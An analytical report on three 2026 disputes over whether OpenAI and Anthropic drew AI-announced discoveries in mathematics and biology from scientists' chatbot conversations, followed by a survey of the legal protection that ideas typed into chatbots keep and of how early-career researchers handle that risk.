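No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic used a scientist's unpublished work, but neither company has published the records that would rule it out. In each of three disputes in the summer and autumn of 2026, a company announced a discovery by its AI, and a scientist responded that he had been developing closely related ideas with that company's product.

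Four explanations could account for such an overlap. Staff or AI agents could have read the scientist's conversations while working on the problem. The company could have trained a model on those conversations earlier, and the model could have absorbed an idea from them. The company could have learned from a rumour which problem was within reach. Or the AI could have found the result independently, from published work.

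Only two of these explanations, direct access and training, would count as capturing ideas through a chatbot. More than one explanation can apply to the same case. For example, a company might choose which problem to work on because of a rumour and take its method from published papers.

### Buckmaster and Alpöge against OpenAI

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This settled a Millennium Prize Problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The night before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had released a closely related result. Alpöge works for Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, but Buckmaster describes their project as a purely personal collaboration.

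For a fluid with velocity u and pressure p, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here ν is the viscosity, which tends to smooth out the motion, and f is an outside force. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, a simpler case that mathematicians see as a step towards Navier–Stokes. The question is whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time.

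The official prize problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Versions A and B involve no outside force and require a proof that the motion always stays smooth. Versions C and D require finding a smooth starting motion and a smooth force that lead to a blow-up.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blow-ups with forces that were not smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge started from that published work and, with much help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, obtained a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations. OpenAI's system proved versions C and D for Navier–Stokes. On the way, it proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no force.

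The dates in the table come from the two sides' own statements.

| Date (2026) | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain the Euler blow-up with a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Check the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language | |
| 28 August | | Begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have been solved; launches agents |
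| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI | The mathematician replies, asking for details and offering computing power |
| 5 September | | Agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI staff twice | Finishes checking the proof in Lean |
| 7 September | Release the Euler result; Buckmaster describes the dispute | |
| 8 September | | Publishes its proof and its first statement about user data |
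| 9 September | | Gives The New York Times a stronger statement |

Both sides agree that OpenAI launched its agents after word of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress had spread, but they differ on how much OpenAI knew. OpenAI says it heard a rumour that it only later connected with the pair. Buckmaster says Alpöge received tips that somebody had passed information about their progress to OpenAI.

The company would have learned from a vague rumour only that the hardest problems might now be solvable. Even that is useful to know before spending "millions of dollars", which OpenAI executives gave as the cost, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A tip that mentioned a smooth force would have been far more useful, because it would have revealed the pair's strategy.

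OpenAI's account of the search fits a vague rumour better. The company says it set agents on every open Millennium problem and a few other problems, some easier. Nearly 100 agents then solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, and OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once.

If the Euler agents started on 1 September, they finished around 3 September, the day Buckmaster emailed OpenAI to say that he and Alpöge had work they were confident in. The timing may be a coincidence, since the Euler result was reason enough to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI didn't say in its post when it moved the agents, and it mentioned only the contact it made on 6 September, not the emails of 3 September.

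The amount of human guidance was also in dispute. Buckmaster says OpenAI staff first told him that they had only given the model the problem statement. During the call he learned that a team had been involved and had tried several approaches. OpenAI's post supports the later account. Staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution, and used Codex to collect each group's best insights and share them with the other groups. People who guide a search this closely can pass on a hint without meaning to, though there is no sign that anyone did.

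The calls also turned into a quarrel over authorship, but Buckmaster's question about Codex is more relevant here. In a passage quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, he says he and Alpöge had put "all our drafts for the whole of this project" into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He was told that the model did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer. He also says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone.

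Joseph Perla runs TrustedRouter, whose software works with OpenAI's. He told Axios that all the AI labs read users' chats and copy their ideas every day, but the coverage includes no evidence for this.

### What OpenAI's two statements cover

OpenAI addressed training in both of its public statements. On 8 September it said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. The next evening it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have affected the system, through training or otherwise.

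Both statements can be true, although the second sounds like a retraction of the first. The first covers everything the two men did with OpenAI's products at any time, while the second covers one man's prompts in one product since about 9 July. The second statement doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts or anything either man typed into ChatGPT.

The project had lasted about a year, so the second statement leaves out roughly ten months of it. The statement does cover the most valuable material, the Euler proof of 15 August and the drafts that followed. Buckmaster says progress before then was slow, as the pair worked through the literature and improved on preliminary results. The older sessions therefore didn't contain the solution, but they could have shown which approach the two specialists had chosen and which variations had failed.

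OpenAI presumably chose two months because it stopped collecting training data for the model before then. If so, it can't rule out the older sessions without checking whether any were used in training. Whether they were would depend partly on whether the pair used personal or business accounts. Buckmaster has said that he pays OpenAI a large bill from his research funds, but he hasn't said which plan or settings he used.

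### How well each explanation fits the fluid-dynamics case

OpenAI argues that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. For the Euler equations, this is a good argument against copying, because OpenAI's agents proved a stronger theorem than the one in the pair's drafts. They proved that a blow-up can happen without any force. This implies that one can happen with a smooth force, since a force of zero is smooth, but a blow-up with a smooth force doesn't imply one without force. The Next Web reports that Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers on the calls, said the model had solved the Euler problem in an entirely different way.

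This is weaker evidence against training, because a model can learn an idea from one proof and use it in another. Buckmaster himself thought their work suggested a path to the Euler equations without a force.

For Navier–Stokes, both sides used a smooth force. Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach, and that hearing the word "forced" on the call alarmed him. But two of the four official versions of the problem include a force, and OpenAI says it gave all four to its agents. If only one approach worked, a successful search would end up using it, even if few people had chosen it before.

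The method also had a public source. Scientific American credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with developing the approach the AI used. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included the two mathematicians' papers. Córdoba told the magazine that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock".

The rumour has the best support of the four explanations, because OpenAI admits that the rumour inspired the effort. It doesn't explain how the agents found the proof, but published work and an enormous amount of computing could. Training on the older sessions remains possible, but experiments on how models learn new facts suggest that a few scattered sessions would probably have had a small effect, unless OpenAI used them in a late and concentrated stage of training.

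There is no public evidence of direct access to the unpublished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that it isolated and monitored the agents. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem.

### Andreas Thom's two questions

Five weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI said that its Astra model had solved ten open problems. One solution was the first known example of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations (reorderings of a finite list) can approximate any finite part of it as closely as desired.

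More exactly, take any finite set F of the group's elements and any small error ε. In a sofic group, it is always possible to choose a number n and match each element g to a permutation σ(g) of n objects so that two conditions hold:

- for g and h in F, σ(gh) agrees with σ(g)σ(h) on all but a fraction ε of the objects;
- for different g and h in F, σ(g) and σ(h) disagree on all but a fraction ε of the objects.

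Mathematicians had wondered for about 27 years whether every group has this property. A proof that one doesn't has to rule out every choice of permutations, however large n is.

Andreas Thom of TU Dresden and Gábor Kun of the Rényi Institute in Budapest had published an approach based on expanders, networks that have few links per point but are hard to split into separate parts. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, the key step of Astra's proof built on their methods. For months before the announcement, Thom and a colleague in Dresden had discussed extensions of that work with ChatGPT.

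Thom emailed Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, to ask whether those discussions had been "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". These are two questions, one about training and one about direct access. As Thom quotes it, Sellke's whole answer was "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

In this reply, "that" could refer to training, to access or to both. Thom objected more strongly in September, when OpenAI denied looking at Buckmaster and Alpöge's data but would not rule out that de-identified data had helped its models. Thom had asked about access and training separately, and OpenAI now distinguished between them. He wrote that the earlier reply "now looks as though it addressed only direct access". He called it "at minimum, unjustifiably broad and materially misleading" and, in hindsight, "plainly dishonest".

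Thom has good reason to call the reply too broad. Sellke gave no grounds for ruling out training and didn't mention any check of Thom's account. The reply may still have been true. If the last conversations used to train Astra dated from before Thom's discussions, for example, Sellke could have ruled out both possibilities without searching for Thom's chats. The reply was dishonest only if Sellke knew it went further than the facts allowed, and the published emails don't show that he did. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts.

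Thom had turned off training on 29 June, about a month before the announcement. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, so those from the spring could still have been eligible for training. For them to have helped, OpenAI would have had to select them, train Astra on them and run the search for a proof by 1 August. The schedule would have been tight, but possible if the chats entered a late stage of training.

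Thom is suspicious mainly because of the approach the model took. He says researchers in the field considered other approaches, particularly those based on quantum games, more promising than his and Kun's, so he wondered how the model had learned their techniques in such detail.

However, the techniques were in published papers, and a popular approach isn't necessarily the one that works. Suppose an AI system tries five approaches and only the least fashionable leads to a proof. The company announces that proof, and to the specialists who developed the approach, the model seems to have followed their work. OpenAI hasn't described Astra's search in as much detail as it later gave for Navier–Stokes, so it is unclear how many approaches the model tried.

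Thom's discussion of the problem with ChatGPT is also less of a coincidence than it seems. Suppose 20 specialists are working on a famous problem, and each has a 20% chance of having recently discussed unpublished ideas about it with ChatGPT. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them has done so is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that when an AI company solves a well-known problem, somebody in the field will often have discussed unpublished ideas about it with the company's chatbot, whether or not the company used them.

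The public accounts contain no sign of a rumour in this case, and OpenAI wouldn't have needed one to pick a famous problem as one of ten. The most likely explanation is independent discovery from Kun and Thom's papers. Training on user conversations is harder to rule out here than for the last two months of Buckmaster's work, because OpenAI has offered Thom only that one sentence.

### Mario Rodríguez Mestre and the viral repeats

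The third dispute concerns a discovery in biology. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents narrowed these down to 3,500 candidate systems, then to 20, which they wrote up for human readers.

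Anthropic highlighted a system that it named ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. ART occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what ART does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had found the same enzymes in 2022, nicknamed them "jumbotrons", and studied them for four years without publishing their findings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre told The New York Times that his team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude. He was concerned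 that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". Recul adds that Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the enzyme systems on a private Claude account.

News coverage has sometimes gone further than Mestre. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) describes him in its headline as suspecting that AI stole his ideas and announcing that he will leave Claude. By 8 October, Mestre was telling CNN that the two discoveries were "essentially the same finding". But he said he wasn't claiming that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and that he couldn't demonstrate it. He thought it more plausible that Anthropic's search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

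### What Anthropic's denial covers

Anthropic told The New York Times that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It also said that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

The claim about training is hard to interpret because Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed training on chats since the autumn of 2025 unless the user opts out. On the broadest reading, it means that no version of Claude had ever learned from a user's conversation, even though Anthropic had been asking for permission for a year. This is possible, since a company can have permission to use data without using it. But Anthropic's older terms also allowed training on chats that users had submitted as feedback, so the broadest reading would mean that Claude had never learned from those either.

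Anthropic may have meant only the model that carried out the search. That narrower claim would still answer Mestre's main complaint if Anthropic said which model it was and when its training data ended, but it would not address his concern about future models.

A training task written from a user's request, or a human trainer's rewritten answer, may contain an idea from a chat without being a transcript of it. Anthropic may have meant to exclude these too, but the quoted reference to "transcripts" doesn't make that clear.

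Whether Anthropic's terms allowed it to train on Mestre's chats also depends on when they took place. Anthropic accepts that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, but claims that Claude was apparently the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein. Mestre says his team had known about the repeats for more than a year, so since before the autumn of 2025. If he discussed them with Claude only under the old terms and never reopened those chats, Anthropic's policy would have excluded them from training by default. If he kept drafting his dissertation in 2026 on a consumer account with the training switch on, the new terms allowed Anthropic to use those chats.

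Anthropic's claim about access also needs more detail. Its announcement describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. Training a model in biology doesn't require anyone to read users' chats, but with a single team, the people doing the research aren't clearly separate from the people training the model. Even if the biologists cannot open chats, it would help to know whether any of the data they use for training comes from chats.

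### Why two teams could find the same repeats

Independent discovery is easier to believe here than in either of the mathematical disputes, because the repeats were already in the viruses' DNA. Anybody who looked next to the right gene could see them, and one of the Claude agents wrote that it could see them "by eye". If a search like Anthropic's would find the repeats half the time without help from Mestre's chats, then finding them can at most double the odds that Anthropic's search had such help, which would raise a suspicion of 1% to about 2%.

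Other specialists also knew something about these enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems." This casts doubt on how new the discovery was, but also makes Mestre's chats a less likely source. Anthropic's scientists could have heard about the enzymes from colleagues and pointed Claude towards them. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's report are senior molecular biologists.

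Mestre prefers a similar explanation, and Anthropic's descriptions leave some room for it. The company's announcement limits its scientists' role to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Its technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis" while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system mostly but not entirely by itself.

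The initial prompt should help show how much the scientists contributed. A request to look for anything unusual near reverse transcriptases would have left most of the work to Claude. If the prompt mentioned repeats in large viruses, the scientists had already chosen the target.

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story, reports Mestre's claim that Anthropic's finding matched his team's work. Anthropic posted a preprint on 11 October, so scientists can now examine its side. Five days later, Recul pointed out that outsiders still couldn't compare the preprint with Mestre's research, which remained unpublished.

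### Who could settle the disputes

Most of the evidence that could separate the four explanations is in the companies' hands.

| Explanation | Evidence that would test it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Logs of who opened the scientist's chats and what the agents read | The company |
| Training | The conversations in each training set, their dates, and the account's settings at the time | The company; the scientist may know the settings |
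| Rumour | Staff messages from before the launch, the first prompts and later instructions | The company and whoever spread the rumour |
| Independent discovery | The agents' messages and the papers they read | The company; the papers are public |

OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used. These would show whether a member of staff had given the model a hint, but not whether the model had learned the idea in training, because such an idea would first appear in the agents' messages as if the model had just thought of it. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, and the most useful would be those in which they first proposed the successful method. If an agent had just read a paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, that would suggest the method came from published work.

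To check whether a scientist's chats were used in training, the company would have to search its training data for them. De-identification makes this harder, because the company may no longer be able to look up the chats by the scientist's name. This may be why OpenAI said it couldn't rule out an influence. But Buckmaster or Thom could supply their old drafts, and OpenAI could search for matching passages. A search by wording might miss a rewritten version or a training task based on the draft, and outsiders would still have to trust the company to search all the relevant data (Can a provider prove what it did not train on?).

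OpenAI could also repeat the experiment with a model trained without any user conversations. If that model found a similar proof, that would show the pair's chats weren't necessary, although they might still have helped the first time. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next. OpenAI is unlikely to repeat such an expensive search just to answer a complaint.

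The scientists have some evidence of their own. Mestre could publish dated drafts describing the repeats, which would show what his team knew before Anthropic's search, but not how Claude found the repeats. Thom could check Astra's proof for a step that he had discussed with ChatGPT and that appears in none of the published papers. An unusual definition or unnecessary assumption from those conversations would be even stronger evidence. No such detail appears in the published accounts of his complaint.

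## What legal protection does an idea keep once it is typed into a chatbot?

The economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why ideas are hard to sell. A buyer can't tell what an idea is worth until he has heard it, and by then he "has in effect acquired it without cost". Property rights would solve this problem if the seller could enforce them, but Arrow thought they could only ever be a partial solution. In his example, someone discovers through elaborate tests that a metal resists high heat. Another inventor who then tries chemically related metals is also using that discovery, and a patent law that made him pay for it would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle".

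An expert who asks a chatbot for help is in much the same position as Arrow's seller, even though she is the one paying. The mathematician can't find out whether the chatbot can repair her argument without giving the argument to the provider. She could ask a human consultant to sign a confidentiality agreement first, but a consumer chatbot account usually comes without one. In the few cases US courts have decided, the lack of such an agreement mattered more than who owned the text. A business contract should preserve more of her rights, but courts have barely tested how much.

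### Copyright

Copyright protects the wording of her draft but not the lemma, so a rival who learns the lemma and writes his own proof does not infringe it. Copying the draft into a training set does use her wording, but she has given permission if she accepted terms that allow training. In the United States, copyright also requires a human author, so the steps the chatbot wrote for her may not be protected. An American author normally has to register a work before suing over it, and few people register drafts.

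### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects ideas. *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists three conditions for protection under US law: the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and it has economic value because they don't know it. A new chip layout would easily meet the last condition, but a lemma might not unless it led to a product or a prize. The law also allows independent development, so a provider would owe nothing if its model found the idea by itself.

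The first ruling on whether ideas developed in a chatbot can be trade secrets went against the user. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, accused OpenAI of taking designs she had worked out in ChatGPT, including persistent memory and a way for several AI agents to collaborate. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed her claims for good on 5 January 2026 (*Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*). Judge Jon Tigar applied a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that people lose their rights in a trade secret if they reveal it to others who are "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information".

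Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output, and that she had accepted those terms only because she couldn't negotiate them. Tigar found both points irrelevant, because her claim depended on whether she had kept the ideas secret. Her copyright claim failed too, since she hadn't registered anything.

Trinidad's case was a poor test of the law. Judge Tigar called it "highly improbable" that she had invented great improvements to ChatGPT by chatting with it, and noted that courts had repeatedly dismissed her similar suits against other AI companies as frivolous. Other judges don't have to follow his ruling, but his reasoning about secrecy would also apply to an engineer with a real invention. He didn't discuss whether Trinidad had turned off training, so it remains undecided whether opting out counts as a reasonable measure to keep an idea secret. Opting out might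 help, but the user has still given the idea to a company that hasn't agreed to keep it confidential.

No court has ruled on business accounts either, so the only guidance is lawyers' opinion. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) compares an enterprise licence to a confidentiality agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure. It warns that a licence alone is unlikely to be enough. A court would probably also ask which employees had access and whether the company had trained them, and an opponent could point to anything the provider kept for abuse monitoring. An employee who uses a personal account for work could undo these protections.

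Better models could also weaken trade secrets that nobody typed into a chatbot. If a model can reconstruct a secret from public sources, a court might decide that anyone can readily find it out. IPWatchdog wrote in April 2026 that it was aware of no reported decision on this.

### Patents

Patents protect inventions, not theorems as such, so they matter more to the chip engineer than to the mathematician. The invention must be new when the engineer applies, and her own earlier disclosure can count against her. According to the Canadian firm Smart & Biggar, the United States and Canada disregard an inventor's own disclosures for 12 months. China allows six months, and only in limited circumstances. The European Patent Office has only narrow exceptions. Stites & Harbison's *Patent Risks of Using AI* notes that the office counts anything made available to the public, anywhere in the world and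 by any means, as a disclosure. Under the office's case law, telling one person who is free to pass the invention on can make it public.

A patent attorney writing on the blog Patentology (2026) knew of no court anywhere that had considered in any depth, by August 2026, whether a prompt counts as public disclosure. The attorney also doubted that judges understood the technology. In a case about legal privilege, a UK tribunal had thought that "open source" AI tools made information public and "closed source" ones did not. But whether a program's code is open doesn't determine who can read a user's prompts.

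Lawyers disagree about whether typing an idea into a chatbot counts as public disclosure. *AI Does Not Destroy Patent Rights* (IPWatchdog, 2026) argues that losing confidentiality is different from publishing, because the public cannot find a prompt in a provider's systems. Golan, Cowles and Chaclas think some recent rulings point towards treating use of a consumer chatbot as public disclosure (*Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*, 2026).

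The first argument seems stronger for an ordinary chat. Judges ruling on consumer chatbots found that users had no guarantee of confidentiality, not that strangers could read what they had typed. But the argument depends on the provider having some duty to keep prompts private, and it wouldn't help an engineer whose shared chat had turned up in Google's search results. An inventor can avoid the question by filing a patent application before discussing the invention with a chatbot.

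### Contracts and data protection law

A contract can protect any idea, including a lemma that doesn't qualify as a trade secret. Business customers can get a promise that the provider won't train on their material or disclose it. Consumer terms often don't mention confidentiality, according to Smart & Biggar. Even a good contract binds only the provider, so the mathematician couldn't use it against a stranger who got her lemma from a later model. Against the provider, she would have to prove a breach and a financial loss, and software contracts usually cap what a customer can recover.

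Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, which can include an expert's own writing. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers were his personal data. A European mathematician can therefore ask a provider for a copy of her chats, ask for their deletion and object to some uses. But she loses these rights over a chat if the provider makes it truly anonymous, because the text no longer relates to an identifiable person. The law also gives her no claim against someone who simply uses the idea in a lemma she typed.

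Disputes over training on conversations can become disputes about privacy. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes litigation alleging that Otter.ai trained its transcription tool on users' conversations, and treats the risk to companies as a matter of privacy and wiretapping law.

### Privilege after the Heppner ruling

Privilege lets people withhold certain communications, such as those between a client and a lawyer, from an opponent in court. It can determine whether a rival in a patent lawsuit gets to read a chat, but it doesn't limit what the provider may do with that chat.

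In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors read a defendant's conversations with Claude. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors, had used Claude to prepare his defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. His lawyers hadn't told him to. FBI agents then seized about 31 documents recording the conversations. Rakoff gave three reasons why attorney–client privilege didn't apply: Claude isn't a lawyer, the conversations weren't confidential, and Heppner hadn't used Claude to get legal advice. He found the third point the hardest to decide. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, he wrote, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

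Rakoff also wrote that Heppner had given up any privilege in his lawyers' advice by typing it into Claude. An inventor who pastes her patent attorney's letter into a consumer chatbot to get a simpler explanation could lose privilege in the same way.

On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's February 2025 privacy policy, in which the company reserved the right to disclose users' data to third parties, including regulators. He also cited the company's use of chats for training, although Anthropic didn't yet train on consumer chats by default. Refusing training would probably not have helped Heppner, because Anthropic would still have had the right to disclose his chats.

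Other courts have been more willing to protect work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a Michigan judge ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a woman representing herself hadn't lost this protection by using ChatGPT, because AI programs are "tools, not persons". Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* argues that the two judges applied the same principles to different facts. In March, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) also sided with a man representing himself in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*. She pointed out that nearly all electronic communication passes through some company's systems, and that nobody thinks Gmail users have given up all privacy.

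The rulings differ partly because of doctrine. Attorney–client privilege requires confidentiality, whereas people usually lose work-product protection only if they make it much more likely that an opponent will get the material. The federal rule for civil cases also protects a party's own work, not just a lawyer's. But Rakoff and Dominguez Braswell also disagree about whether users can reasonably expect any privacy from a chatbot whose maker collects data for training. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and a threat to people who rely on AI for legal help, while *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, an article from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, defends his view of privilege.

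### Other people's ideas

Even if the mathematician never uses a chatbot, a referee could paste her manuscript into one without her knowledge, and the referee's settings would determine whether the provider could train on it. In *I can't help falling in love with AI*, written for the UK Research Integrity Office, Hodgkinson (2023) advised peer reviewers and editors not to use chatbots, partly because doing so often breaches confidentiality. He warned that a model trained on a manuscript might closely reproduce it in response to a specific enough prompt. The US National Institutes of Health has banned reviewers of grant applications from using generative AI since 2023.

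Lawyers and clinicians have more freedom to share confidential information with chatbots, but only under certain conditions. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs. The US patent office says in slides for patent practitioners that using AI tools can also raise export-control and national-security problems. US health privacy rules generally let a hospital share identifiable patient records with a software company only if a contract requires the company to protect them. Those rules stop applying once the hospital has properly removed the identifying details, so they protect the patient but not a doctor's unpublished observation about the case.

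Courts have started to write such conditions into protective orders, which govern confidential documents exchanged in a lawsuit. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell allowed the parties to enter such documents only into AI tools whose providers are contractually barred from storing or using them for training and from disclosing them unnecessarily. The provider must also delete them on request. She acknowledged that this ruled out most cheap tools and disadvantaged people without lawyers.

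A Kansas ruling of 2 December 2026 extends the problem to coding agents. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes the case. Airbnb was suing Alan Tillman over a trademark. He kept the company's confidential files on his own hard drive, let OpenAI's Codex read them, and told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded." The judge held that giving Codex access to the files was the same as submitting them.

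The protective order had required Tillman to certify in writing, before using any AI tool, that he could delete the files from it. He said he could erase his own copies but couldn't confirm what remained in the provider's retention and backup systems. He also said he had at least a Business-level plan, so paying for a higher tier hadn't given him a way to check. An engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement with a customer could face the same problem if she opens a coding agent in a folder that contains the customer's files.

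### If a provider breaks its promise

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead users about their data, and it has made some of them delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company it had accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face-recognition models it developed with users' photos. A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' consent.

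A user can ask the Commission to investigate but can't enforce its law herself. Both companies also agreed to their orders in settlements, and their models were small and specialised. Deleting a general-purpose model that cost billions of dollars would be a far harsher penalty, and a regulator would presumably want strong evidence before seeking it. Deletion also wouldn't give the mathematician back her priority if someone else had already published the lemma.

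She could sue the provider for breach of contract or, if the lemma qualified, for misusing a trade secret. The most encouraging precedent is JPMorgan's case against Argus, a data company it accused of taking credit-card data that the bank had supplied for regulators and using it in benchmarking studies. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the bank had explicitly opted out of those studies. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) let JPMorgan's federal trade secret claim go ahead. If other judges follow him, an owner who hands over data for one purpose can still have rights when the recipient uses it for another. But Bibas decided only that the case could continue, and a bank's arrangement with a regulatory intermediary is very different from ChatGPT's consumer terms.

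Proving that the provider used the idea is harder. In 2025 xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken when they accepted jobs at OpenAI. The judge dismissed the claim in February 2026 because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself had acquired or used any of the material. The same judge dismissed xAI's new complaint in *X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI, Inc.* without letting xAI amend it again. A chatbot user's case would differ because the provider plainly received her idea, but she would still have to show that the provider used it.

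Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes how plaintiffs have used indirect evidence of copying in cases about older technology. The self-driving company WeRide persuaded a court that a rival founded by its former chief executive couldn't have developed its driving system honestly in ten weeks. The rival had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. In another case, the software company Autodesk pointed out that a competitor's program contained the same unusual bugs as Autodesk's own.

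WeRide's argument about speed is much weaker against an AI company. OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, so a fast result is no longer a sign of copying. Evidence like that in Autodesk still works, such as a needless assumption from the mathematician's draft that reappears in a model's proof. Without such evidence, a judge may dismiss her case before she can demand the provider's training records, which would contain the proof.

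## Are the most expert users staying away?

Hundreds of mathematicians have pledged to do their research without AI, but they don't give confidentiality as the reason. The evidence about confidentiality comes mainly from interviews with early-career researchers. Many of them feared losing their ideas to a chatbot but kept using one anyway, often without sharing everything. This evidence doesn't show whether leading experts are keeping their best problems to themselves.

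An expert who fears idea capture can give up AI, use it only for tasks that reveal none of their ideas, move to a protected or local system, or use it fully and accept the risk. These responses are hard to tell apart from outside. For example, a mathematician who asks ChatGPT only to tidy her English will look like a satisfied customer in the usage figures, even though she never shows it her mathematical work.

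### What 44 early-career researchers do

*Investigating Novice Researchers' Perceptions of Research Privacy Within LLM-Assisted Workflows* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 44 people, each lasting about 40 minutes. Forty were master's or doctoral students, three were assistant professors and one worked for a company. Most were recruited through the Chinese platforms RedBook and WeChat. Twenty-eight worked in the social sciences or humanities and only five in the natural or life sciences.

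The conversations were fairly open, and the team sorted the answers into themes and counted how many people raised each one. A count of six therefore means that six people mentioned doing something, and some of the other 38 may do it without having mentioned it. The groups in the table also overlap.

| Response | What participants described | Number out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding AI for some work | Thinking up ideas without it | 6 |
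| Holding part back | Removing or disguising sensitive details first | 15 |
| Holding part back | Doing the core work by hand and using AI for the final polish | 9 |
| Holding part back | Splitting an idea or document into pieces | 7 |
| Protected or local systems | Isolating their data, often with a model on their own machines | 9 |
| Use despite worry | Feeling torn between needing the tools and fearing exposure | 8 |

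Twenty-one participants, nearly half, worried that their unpublished ideas or manuscripts would leak. Fourteen feared that a chatbot might pass one user's insight to another, while eight had no concerns about leaks. But everyone in the study had already used chatbots for research, so the study can't show how many people avoid them altogether.

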